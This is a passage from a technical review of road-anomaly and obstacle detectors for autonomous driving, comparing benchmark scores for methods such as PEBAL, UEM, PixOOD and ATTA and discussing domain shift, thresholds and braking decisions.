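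On the hidden test set of RoadAnomaly21, Maskomaly, which uses no outlier training, reached an AP of 93.4% and an FPR95 of 6.9%. Both are better than the 90.9% and 11.6% of RbA with outlier training, though UNO reached 96.3% and 2.0%. A detector without outlier training can therefore compete on large roadside objects.

Both Maskomaly and the extended version still depend partly on anomalies. The developers chose the four queries because they respond to anomalous objects, so they had to look at such objects first. The query numbers are also specific to one trained network. A developer who retrains Mask2Former may have to repeat the search, because queries take on their roles during training.

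### Are pasted anomalies still necessary?

Road Anomaly, whose labels are public, allows the widest comparison because nearly all these detectors have published results on it. The figures come from the papers by Mu and colleagues, He and colleagues, Yan and Elger, and Nayal, Salloum and colleagues.

| Detector | Outlier data in training | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | none | 96.4 | 4.3 |
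| LARAD | pasted and relocated objects | 94.1 | 4.0 |
| UEM | pasted objects | 92.9 | 9.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | generated scenes and objects | 90.2 | 7.5 |
| DOoD | none | 89.1 | 8.8 |
| UNO | pasted objects | 88.5 | 7.4 |
| cDNP | none | 85.6 | 9.8 |
| RbA | pasted objects | 85.4 | 6.9 |
| VL-Anomaly | COCO outliers | 79.2 | 12.9 |
| RbA without outliers | none | 78.5 | 11.8 |
| Yan and Elger | none, but queries chosen for their response to anomalies | 75.6 | 28.9 |
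| InternImage clusters | none | 50.0 | 61.6 |

Three detectors trained without outlier data match or exceed RbA's AP here, and PixOOD has the highest AP of all. PEBAL, which trains on pasted objects but uses an older network, reached only 45.1%. On this set, good features and a careful model of normal pixels can replace outlier training. They also avoid the loss of accuracy on the known classes that outlier training causes, at least where the segmentation network stays frozen.

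UEM and PixOOD offer the closest comparison for judging how much pasted objects still add, because both use DINOv2 and a likelihood ratio. Each cell gives AP and FPR95 in per cent.

| Test set | Labels | UEM | PixOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | hidden | 94.4 / 0.10 | 88.9 / 0.30 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | hidden | 95.6 / 4.7 | 68.9 / 54.3 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | public | 81.0 / 1.5 | 85.1 / 4.5 |
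| Road Anomaly | public | 92.9 / 9.0 | 96.4 / 4.3 |

UEM has the higher AP on both test sets with hidden labels, and PixOOD has the higher AP on both with public labels. Public labels make it easier to choose settings that suit the test images, so the results on hidden labels deserve more weight. An outdated entry for PixOOD could also explain this pattern, particularly on RoadAnomaly21. PixOOD's feature size suggests that it uses a larger DINOv2 than UEM, so comparing the two does not completely isolate the effect of outlier training.

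On RoadObstacle21 at 95% recall, about three-quarters of the pixels that UEM flags belong to an obstacle, compared with about half for PixOOD, so UEM raises far fewer false alarms. This gap and the large gains from entropy training on DINOv2 suggest that outlier data helps even when the features are very good. It matters most for simple scores such as entropy, and less for a detector with a detailed model of normal pixels.

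Even the detectors trained without outlier data benefit from images of objects that never appear in Cityscapes, because they build on DINOv2 and CLIP, which were pretrained on much broader collections. These networks can already represent a moose or a sofa, so pretraining may serve one purpose of the pasted objects, which is to expose the network to things from outside street scenes. Pasted objects also provide labels for which unfamiliar things the detector should flag, and general pretraining does not.

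A direct test would replace PixOOD's assumed distribution for unknown objects with one fitted to pasted objects, change nothing else, and submit both versions to the hidden tests. Until someone runs this test, developers have good reason to keep pasted or generated outliers where false alarms on the road are a serious problem. The case for modelling only normal data is stronger where developers cannot predict what an anomaly will look like, as in Vojíř and colleagues' factory images.

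## What the detectors miss on real roads

On RoadObstacle21, PEBAL has an AP of only 5.0%. An ordinary segmentation network without outlier training reaches 15.7% when its top softmax probability is used to detect anomalies, and entropy training reaches 85.1%. Yet PEBAL had the best results on LostAndFound when Tian and colleagues published it, with an AP of 78.3%. Both datasets contain small objects on the road and are scored only on the road area, so object size and scoring rules can explain little of the difference.

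### Why PEBAL fails on RoadObstacle21

PEBAL responds to the obstacles. On average it covers them better than the softmax score does (a mean sIoU of 29.9% compared with 19.7%), and its FPR95 is lower (12.7% compared with 16.6%). But it scores a lot of plain road even higher than the obstacles. If 3% of the road pixels, about as much road as ten of the 327 images contain, outscored every obstacle pixel, AP would be only about 5% even if the detector ranked everything else perfectly. The FPR95 of 12.7% shows that PEBAL's actual errors are more widespread than that.

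*ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) provides the best evidence about the cause. Its method, anomaly-aware test-time adaptation, adjusts a trained detector to each new image without labels. It raised PEBAL's AP on RoadObstacle21 from 5.0% to 76.5% and cut FPR95 from 12.7% to 2.8%. The trained network must therefore have contained most of the information needed to find the obstacles, but unfamiliar images kept it from using that information.

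A simulation in the ATTA paper shows how badly detectors can perform when image conditions change. The paper added fog, colour changes and blur to the Fishyscapes Static validation images, each with a probability of one half. The objects and streets stayed the same. The table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent.

| Detector | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 19.1 / 24.0 | 10.5 / 100 |
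| Energy without outlier training | 41.7 / 17.8 | 22.4 / 89.9 |
| Entropy training | 72.9 / 13.6 | 52.3 / 100 |
| PEBAL | 92.1 / 1.5 | 57.0 / 97.2 |
| PEBAL with ATTA | 93.6 / 1.2 | 87.1 / 2.9 |

Fog caused most of the drop in PEBAL's AP, which fell to 1.6% with fog alone but stayed at 81.9% with colour changes and 89.5% with blur. But the simulation does not explain why PEBAL does so much worse than the other detectors on RoadObstacle21, because entropy training also did poorly on the altered images, with a lower AP than PEBAL.

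One possible reason is PEBAL's use of energy. If a wet or gravelly road lowers all the logits by 6, a road pixel's energy rises from −12 to −6, which is PEBAL's target for unknown objects, even though the softmax probabilities do not change. But energy cannot be the whole explanation, because RPL also uses it and trains on pasted COCO objects, yet reaches an AP of 85.9% on RoadObstacle21.

Fixed energy margins may also cause some of the misses. Tian and colleagues varied the margins only on LostAndFound, where the changes made little difference. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao and colleagues compared fixed targets with a loss that depends only on the difference between known and unknown pixels. On the 30 RoadObstacle21 validation images, AP was 95.0% with fixed targets and 95.2% without them. Fixed targets can therefore work on these roads, at least when the training images include varied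 weather and surroundings, as they did in this comparison.

PEBAL also trains only the last block of the network. Its loss gave far better results on these images when it was used to train RPL's much larger added module. This suggests that PEBAL is limited by how few weights it trains, but the module's different position in the network could also explain the improvement.

No experiment has isolated the cause of PEBAL's weakness. Most likely, unfamiliar road surfaces and light change the network's internal features, and PEBAL's small final block, trained only on Cityscapes streets, cannot correct for the change. PEBAL also did poorly on street scenes with generated objects in bad weather and at night, where Gao and colleagues measured an AP of 20.7% for PEBAL and 77.8% for RPL.

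### Pasted and real objects on Fishyscapes

Fishyscapes has one hidden test set with pasted objects and one with real ones, so it offers a rough check on whether detectors learn to recognise pasting. The table gives Tian and colleagues' figures for AP and FPR95, in per cent. Standardised max logits rescales the largest logit separately for each class.

| Detector | Outlier data in training | Static (pasted) | LostAndFound (real) |
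|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | none | 12.9 / 39.8 | 1.8 / 44.9 |
| Standardised max logits | none | 53.1 / 19.6 | 31.1 / 21.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | none | 48.7 / 15.1 | 9.8 / 38.5 |
| Feature density | none | 62.1 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 47.2 |
| SynBoost | void regions of Cityscapes | 72.6 / 18.8 | 43.2 / 15.8 |
| Two-head network | pasted patches | 96.8 / 0.3 | 31.3 / 19.0 |
| PEBAL | pasted objects | 92.4 / 1.7 | 44.2 / 7.6 |

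PEBAL loses 48 points of AP on real objects, and the two-head network of Bevandić and colleagues loses 65. Detectors trained without pasted objects lose AP too, so pasting cannot explain the whole gap. Much of the gap arises because anomalies cover about 2.5% of the pixels in Static and 0.3% in LostAndFound.

At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels, about 58% of the pixels PEBAL flags on Static are anomalous. If anomalous pixels were as rare there as in LostAndFound and the false positive rate stayed the same, that share would fall to 14%. The actual share on LostAndFound is about 4%, because the false positive rate is also higher there. Rarity therefore accounts for more of PEBAL's drop than worse detection does.

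Rarity alone would lower the two-head network's share from 89% to 50%, but it actually falls to 1.5%. The network's FPR95 is 66 times as high on real objects as on pasted ones, compared with about 4 times for PEBAL and 1.1 to 2.7 times for the detectors without outlier data. These ratios exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because even a small increase can multiply a rate that starts near zero.

Pasting does not explain all of the drop, even for the two-head network. Small objects are harder to detect, and Bevandić and colleagues halved FPR95 on the real objects just by varying the size of the training patches. Retraining RPL and RbA on generated objects also improved their scores on Static, which should have fallen if the detectors relied on cut edges. Pasting probably explains a small part of PEBAL's gap and a larger part of the two-head network's, but no one has tested the same objects both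 pasted into images and physically placed on the road.

### How domain shift causes false alarms

An anomaly score measures how unfamiliar a pixel looks, and even an empty road can look unfamiliar. This is why ordinary pixels scored higher in the POC tests with foreign streets and bad weather.

Performance can drop most for detectors that model only the statistics of Cityscapes. Learned embedding density, one of the methods Chan and colleagues tested, estimates how common a pixel's features are in Cityscapes. It reached an AP of 61.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, which was filmed with the same camera as Cityscapes on similar streets, but only 0.8% on RoadObstacle21. On RoadObstacle21 it missed 145 of the 388 obstacles, about as many as entropy training, but raised 10,972 false alarms. Chan and colleagues attribute such results to the variety of road surfaces.

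Familiar types of object can also look unusual. Gao and colleagues found that outlier-trained detectors gave high scores to cars in unusual colours and pedestrians in unusual clothes. On Road Anomaly, Zhang and colleagues noticed differences in image style, geography and the appearance of object parts, which caused false alarms that simple processing of the logits did not remove. Pretraining on Vistas as well as Cityscapes helped, which suggests that training on a wider range of ordinary streets is part of the solution.

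### Adapting the detector to each image

ATTA works in two steps. The first concerns batch normalisation, a standard layer that subtracts a mean from each internal feature and divides by a standard deviation. A trained network normally uses the means and deviations of its training images, which may be wrong for a foggy street. ATTA compares them with those of the new image $x$ at every such layer $l$ and turns the total difference into a probability of domain shift:

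$$P=\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{a+\sum_l \text{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_l(x),\sigma_l(x))\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mu_l^{\text{train}},\sigma_l^{\text{train}})\big)}{b}\right).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ, and the training data set $a$ and $b$. The layer then uses a mixture of the two means,

$$\hat\mu_l=P\,\mu_l(x)+(1-P)\,\mu_l^{\text{train}},$$

and mixes the variances in the same way. Suppose that a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and that fog raises its mean to 2. With the training statistics, an average pixel in the fog comes out as 2, which looks unusual. If $P$ is 0.9, the mean becomes 1.8 and the same pixel comes out as 0.2.

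ATTA's second step trains the network on its own output. It fits two bell curves to the anomaly scores in the image and treats the one with the higher scores as the unknown objects. It labels pixels with an outlier probability below 0.3 as normal and those above 0.6 as unknown, and ignores the rest. It then makes one training update to the final block, giving unknown pixels extra weight because they are rare. ATTA restores the network to its original state before the next image.

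The table shows the effect on PEBAL, with AP and FPR95 in per cent.

| Test set | PEBAL | PEBAL with ATTA |
|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | 5.0 / 12.7 | 76.5 / 2.8 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 49.1 / 40.8 | 67.0 / 31.6 |
| Road Anomaly | 45.1 / 44.6 | 59.1 / 33.6 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, hidden | 44.2 / 7.6 | 55.9 / 4.7 |
| Fishyscapes Static, hidden | 92.4 / 1.7 | 94.7 / 0.7 |

On Road Anomaly, the first step, normalisation, raised AP to 55.8% on its own, and the second alone raised it to 48.1%, so normalisation accounted for most of the improvement. Gao and colleagues did not test the steps separately on RoadObstacle21.

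An older method always uses only the new image's statistics instead of mixing them with those from training, and it lowered PEBAL's AP from 58.8% to 35.0% on the Fishyscapes LostAndFound validation images. A single image of a familiar street gives a poorer estimate of the right mean than thousands of training images do.

ATTA does little for a weak detector. It raised the AP of plain energy on those images only from 16.1% to 17.5%. Even with ATTA, PEBAL remains behind entropy training on RoadObstacle21, where its mean component F1 is 36.6%. ATTA's second step may also cause problems on an empty road, since it fits a curve for unknown objects even when there are none. The benchmark images can't be used to measure how often this causes problems, because they were chosen for their obstacles.

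ATTA also slows detection. On an older graphics card, it took 2.7 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds for the detector alone. A car at 50 km/h covers 37 m in 2.7 seconds. If the system checks for domain shift only once per stretch of similar road, the time falls to 1.5 seconds. Carrying the adapted weights from one image to the next raised FPR95 on Road Anomaly from 33.6% to between 51% and 68%, depending on the order of the images. Road Anomaly consists of unrelated web photographs, so the result may not hold for consecutive frames from one drive.

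### Training on unfamiliar streets and objects together

*Generalize or Detect?* tackles the problem before the car is on the road. Gao and colleagues train on generated scenes in which both the surroundings and the objects are new, and they teach the detector to treat the two differently. Let $u$ be the anomaly score of a pixel. The subscript $o$ stands for an unknown object, $i$ for a known pixel in an original street scene, and $c$ for a known pixel in a generated one. The loss is

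$$\sum_{o,i}\max(0,\lambda_1-(u_o-u_i))+\sum_{o,c}\max(0,\lambda_2-(u_o-u_c))+\sum_{c,i}\max(0,\lambda_3+u_c-u_i).$$

The first two sums push the scores of unknown objects above those of known pixels, whether or not the street looks familiar. The third compares only matching pairs of images and keeps a snowy road from scoring much higher than the same road without snow. Suppose a crate scores −6 and a snowy road −7. The crate would meet a fixed target of −6 for unknown objects, but with $\lambda_2=4$, the second sum still adds a loss of 3 because the crate scores only one point above the road.

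Training has two stages. The first adjusts only the layer that computes the anomaly score, and this alone doubled performance on the SegmentMeIfYouCan validation images. The second also trains the features.

Gao and colleagues compared this with methods that address only one side of the problem. ACDC-POC has 200 scenes with generated objects, in bad weather or at night, and MUAD is a simulated driving dataset. All the detectors in the table use DeepLabv3+. Each cell gives AP, FPR95 and mIoU as percentages.

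| Training | ACDC-POC | MUAD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9 / 55.5 / 46.9 | 1.3 / 72.8 / 29.5 |
| Random colour changes and blur | 2.1 / 72.8 / 48.6 | 1.0 / 81.1 / 29.4 |
| PEBAL | 20.7 / 14.4 / 45.6 | 7.8 / 47.6 / 29.1 |
| RPL | 77.8 / 1.2 / 46.4 | 27.7 / 24.5 / 29.9 |
| Outlier training with colour changes and blur | 80.7 / 1.3 / 46.8 | 21.0 / 20.4 / 27.8 |
| Gao and colleagues | 82.4 / 1.0 / 54.1 | 36.1 / 18.7 / 31.3 |

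Training the network to ignore colour and blur improved its segmentation of known classes in bad weather but made it worse at finding unknown objects. It had apparently learned to overlook some of the differences that reveal such objects. PEBAL was better than the standard network at detecting unknown objects but slightly worse at segmentation.

ACDC-POC favours the new method a little, since Stable Diffusion generated both its test objects and the training scenes. RoadObstacle21 has real obstacles, and the gains are smaller. The new method reaches 90.7% AP with DeepLabv3+, compared with 85.9% for RPL, and 95.3% with Mask2Former, compared with 93.3% for Mask2Anomaly on the same backbone. It also does worse on classes that Stable Diffusion generates poorly.

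### How many obstacles the detectors miss

A detector can score an AP above 90% and still miss many objects, because large obstacles supply most of the pixels. Chan and colleagues counted whole components in their original RoadObstacle21 study. The table shows how many of the 388 obstacles each method missed, and how many false alarms it raised, at three levels of required overlap. Road inpainting is the repainting method of Lis and colleagues.

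| Detector | Overlap above 0.25 | Above 0.50 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 255 / 1,494 | 326 / 1,503 | 372 / 1,517 |
| Road inpainting | 79 / 580 | 131 / 586 | 240 / 611 |
| SynBoost | 133 / 352 | 185 / 363 | 286 / 414 |
| Entropy training | 136 / 151 | 177 / 158 | 247 / 174 |

Entropy training had the highest F1 in the study. Even at the loosest overlap threshold, it missed 35% of the obstacles and raised a false alarm in roughly every second image. Road inpainting missed far fewer obstacles but raised nearly four times as many false alarms. An obstacle can count as missed even when the detector flags a fifth of its area.

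Newer detectors do better. Shoeb and colleagues list component scores for RoadObstacle21, given here as percentages. Mean sIoU measures how well the detector covers the real obstacles, and mean PPV measures how much of each flagged region lies on a real obstacle.

| Detector | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment-level detector | 62.9 | 81.9 | 78.4 |
| UNO | 71.0 | 72.2 | 77.7 |
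| RbA | 53.3 | 59.1 | 57.4 |
| Entropy training | 47.9 | 62.6 | 48.5 |
| UEM | 57.9 | 41.2 | 43.3 |

The survey does not list missed objects separately. If a detector made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, an F1 of 78.4% would correspond to about 84 of each, and 48.5% to about 200. The original study reported a higher mean F1 for entropy training, 54.2%, with the same sIoU and PPV, so the two sets of F1 scores may not be fully comparable.

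Pixel scores reveal little about how well a detector picks out whole objects. UEM has one of the highest pixel-level APs on this set, but on average, less than half of each region it flags lies on an obstacle.

Separating neighbouring objects is harder still. In *OoDIS*, Nekrasov and colleagues require a separate mask for each object and count objects as small as 10 pixels. The best of their three methods, UGainS, uses RbA to find suspicious regions and the Segment Anything Model to outline the objects in them. On RoadObstacle21 its AP for whole objects was 27.2%, or 46.5% when a mask had to overlap its object by only half. Mask2Anomaly reached 17.2% and often merged objects that stood close together. All three methods performed poorly on small and distant objects. UGainS can give the Segment Anything Model only a limited number of starting points, so small regions may get none.

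If a detector merges two crates into one object, the error hardly matters because the car has to stop for both. Merging a group of sheep matters more because they may walk off in different directions.

### What the benchmark scores leave out

The benchmark uses the test labels to pick the threshold for the component scores, so a developer could not have chosen it. Shoeb and colleagues point out that some detectors work only within a narrow range of thresholds. The entropy-trained detector, for example, missed nearly three times as many LostAndFound objects at a threshold of 0.7 as at 0.3.

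Domain shift makes the threshold harder to choose because it changes the scores. A threshold of −9 separates road at −12 from a crate at −6. If rain lowers every logit by 4, the road's score rises to −8 and the detector flags the whole lane. The crate may still score higher than the road, so AP could stay high even though the detector is useless at its chosen threshold.

RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound-NoKnown also count only the road area in the score, which in effect gives the detector the road's location. A real car needs another network to find the road, and that network may cut an obstacle out of the road area by mistake. The task is much harder when the whole scene is scored. SynBoost has an FPR95 of 4.6% and a mean F1 of 53.0% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. On the Fishyscapes LostAndFound validation images, which come from the same recordings but are scored with the background included,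 its FPR95 is 30.9% and its mean F1 is 38.0%.

Shoeb and colleagues also object to deleting predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21, which discards correct detections of small objects and hides scattered false alarms. With the focal length that Lis and colleagues assumed for these images, a box 20 cm wide and high covers 50 pixels at a distance of about 64 m. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs about the same distance to stop, not counting the time to process the image, so on fast roads the deleted detections are the ones that would leave enough time to react.

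### Obstacles in video

A car sees an obstacle many times as it approaches, so a miss in one frame may be harmless, and a false alarm that vanishes in the next frame is easy to dismiss. Single images cannot show which errors persist. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai and colleagues tested nine image-based detectors, two video networks and two new video methods on four sets of recordings:

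- LostAndFound, with 1,779 frames from Germany
- SOS, with 1,004 frames from Germany
- LidarSOD, with 2,421 frames from India
- AsRO, with 12,480 frames from China, taken from the Apolloscape driving data

They measured consistency over several frames. Let $A_t$ be the true obstacle pixels in frame $t$ and $\hat A_t$ the predicted ones. Video consistency is the share of pixels belonging to an obstacle in all $T$ frames that the detector also flags in all of them:

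$$\text{VC}=\frac{|(\hat A_1\cap\dots\cap\hat A_T)\cap(A_1\cap\dots\cap A_T)|}{|A_1\cap\dots\cap A_T|}.$$

A detector that flags everything would score 100% on this measure. Rai and colleagues therefore also calculate it for the background and take the harmonic mean of the two scores, called VC\*, which would be zero for such a detector.

The table gives FPR95, component F1 and VC\* as percentages. CC-SAM2, one of the new methods, is trained without outliers. It adds a decoder for known classes to the Segment Anything Model 2, a version built for video.

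| Detector | LostAndFound | SOS | LidarSOD | AsRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 36.1 / 44.3 / 52.1 | 21.0 / 31.4 / 60.2 | 26.1 / 14.6 / 37.5 | – |
| Mask2Anomaly | 22.8 / 41.3 / 48.9 | 25.1 / 32.0 / 52.4 | 46.4 / 7.6 / 26.4 | 64.6 / 0.4 / 0.02 |
| EAM | 93.3 / 46.7 / 49.3 | 64.4 / 28.8 / 43.8 | 30.9 / 14.9 / 37.8 | 99.7 / 0.5 / 1.6 |
| CC-SAM2 | 6.2 / 14.7 / 54.2 | 3.7 / 28.1 / 43.3 | 25.6 / 3.3 / 40.5 | 3.9 / 0.5 / 8.3 |

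CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on every set, but image-based detectors are better at finding whole objects on the three shorter sets. On the long Chinese sequences, every detector has an F1 below 1%. The choice of objects may partly explain this, since AsRO counts road poles and tricycles as obstacles, while a network trained on Cityscapes can reasonably classify them as poles and motorcycles.

Rai and colleagues conclude that information from earlier frames reduces false alarms, but their results support this only weakly. On SOS, scoring by the largest logit of an image-based network gave more consistent results than CC-SAM2. Giving CC-SAM2 eight frames at a time instead of two lowered its AP there from 65.3% to 16.9%. Rai and colleagues suggest that the frames, about three per second, were too far apart for a longer history to help. CC-SAM2's low FPR95 may come more from the general features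 of the Segment Anything Model 2 than from its memory of earlier frames.

The recordings also confirm that detectors do worse in unfamiliar places. All the detectors shown on the Indian streets raised many false alarms, and more at night. The benchmark is lenient on small obstacles, because Rai and colleagues removed those smaller than 100 pixels from LidarSOD and those smaller than 225 pixels from LostAndFound and SOS.

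### From alarm to action

Suppose that a detector flags something in the lane and the probability of a real obstacle is $p$. If hitting it would cost $H$ and braking for nothing would cost $B$, the car should brake when

$$p>\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If a collision is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake once the probability of a collision reaches about 5%. For an empty plastic bag, the harm of hitting it, $H$, is close to zero, and the car should almost never brake hard because the driver behind may not stop in time. An anomaly score is not a probability unless someone calibrates it, and it can't be used to estimate $H$ because it does not distinguish a bag from a block of concrete.

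A sensible response would therefore come in stages. After a faint or distant alarm, the car could slow down gently and check the next frames, ideally with LiDAR or radar to measure the object's height. An alarm that persists in the car's path would justify changing lanes or stopping. However, the car keeps moving during each extra check. At 100 km/h, it travels 15 m in the 0.55 seconds that PEBAL needs for one image, and 75 m in the 2.7 seconds that ATTA needs.

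The right manoeuvre also depends on what the object might do next. Shoeb and colleagues note that a vehicle needs to respond differently to an animal than to lost cargo, and differently to a pedestrian in an unfamiliar outfit than to a roadside billboard. They find little research on how these detectors affect a vehicle's planning.

Two of the survey's three authors work at Continental, a large car parts supplier. The survey treats use in vehicles largely as future work and calls for faster, smaller models that can run on a car's own hardware alongside its other networks. Benchmark studies test recorded images, not the software in operators' cars, so they cannot show whether a robotaxi operator already uses this kind of detector.
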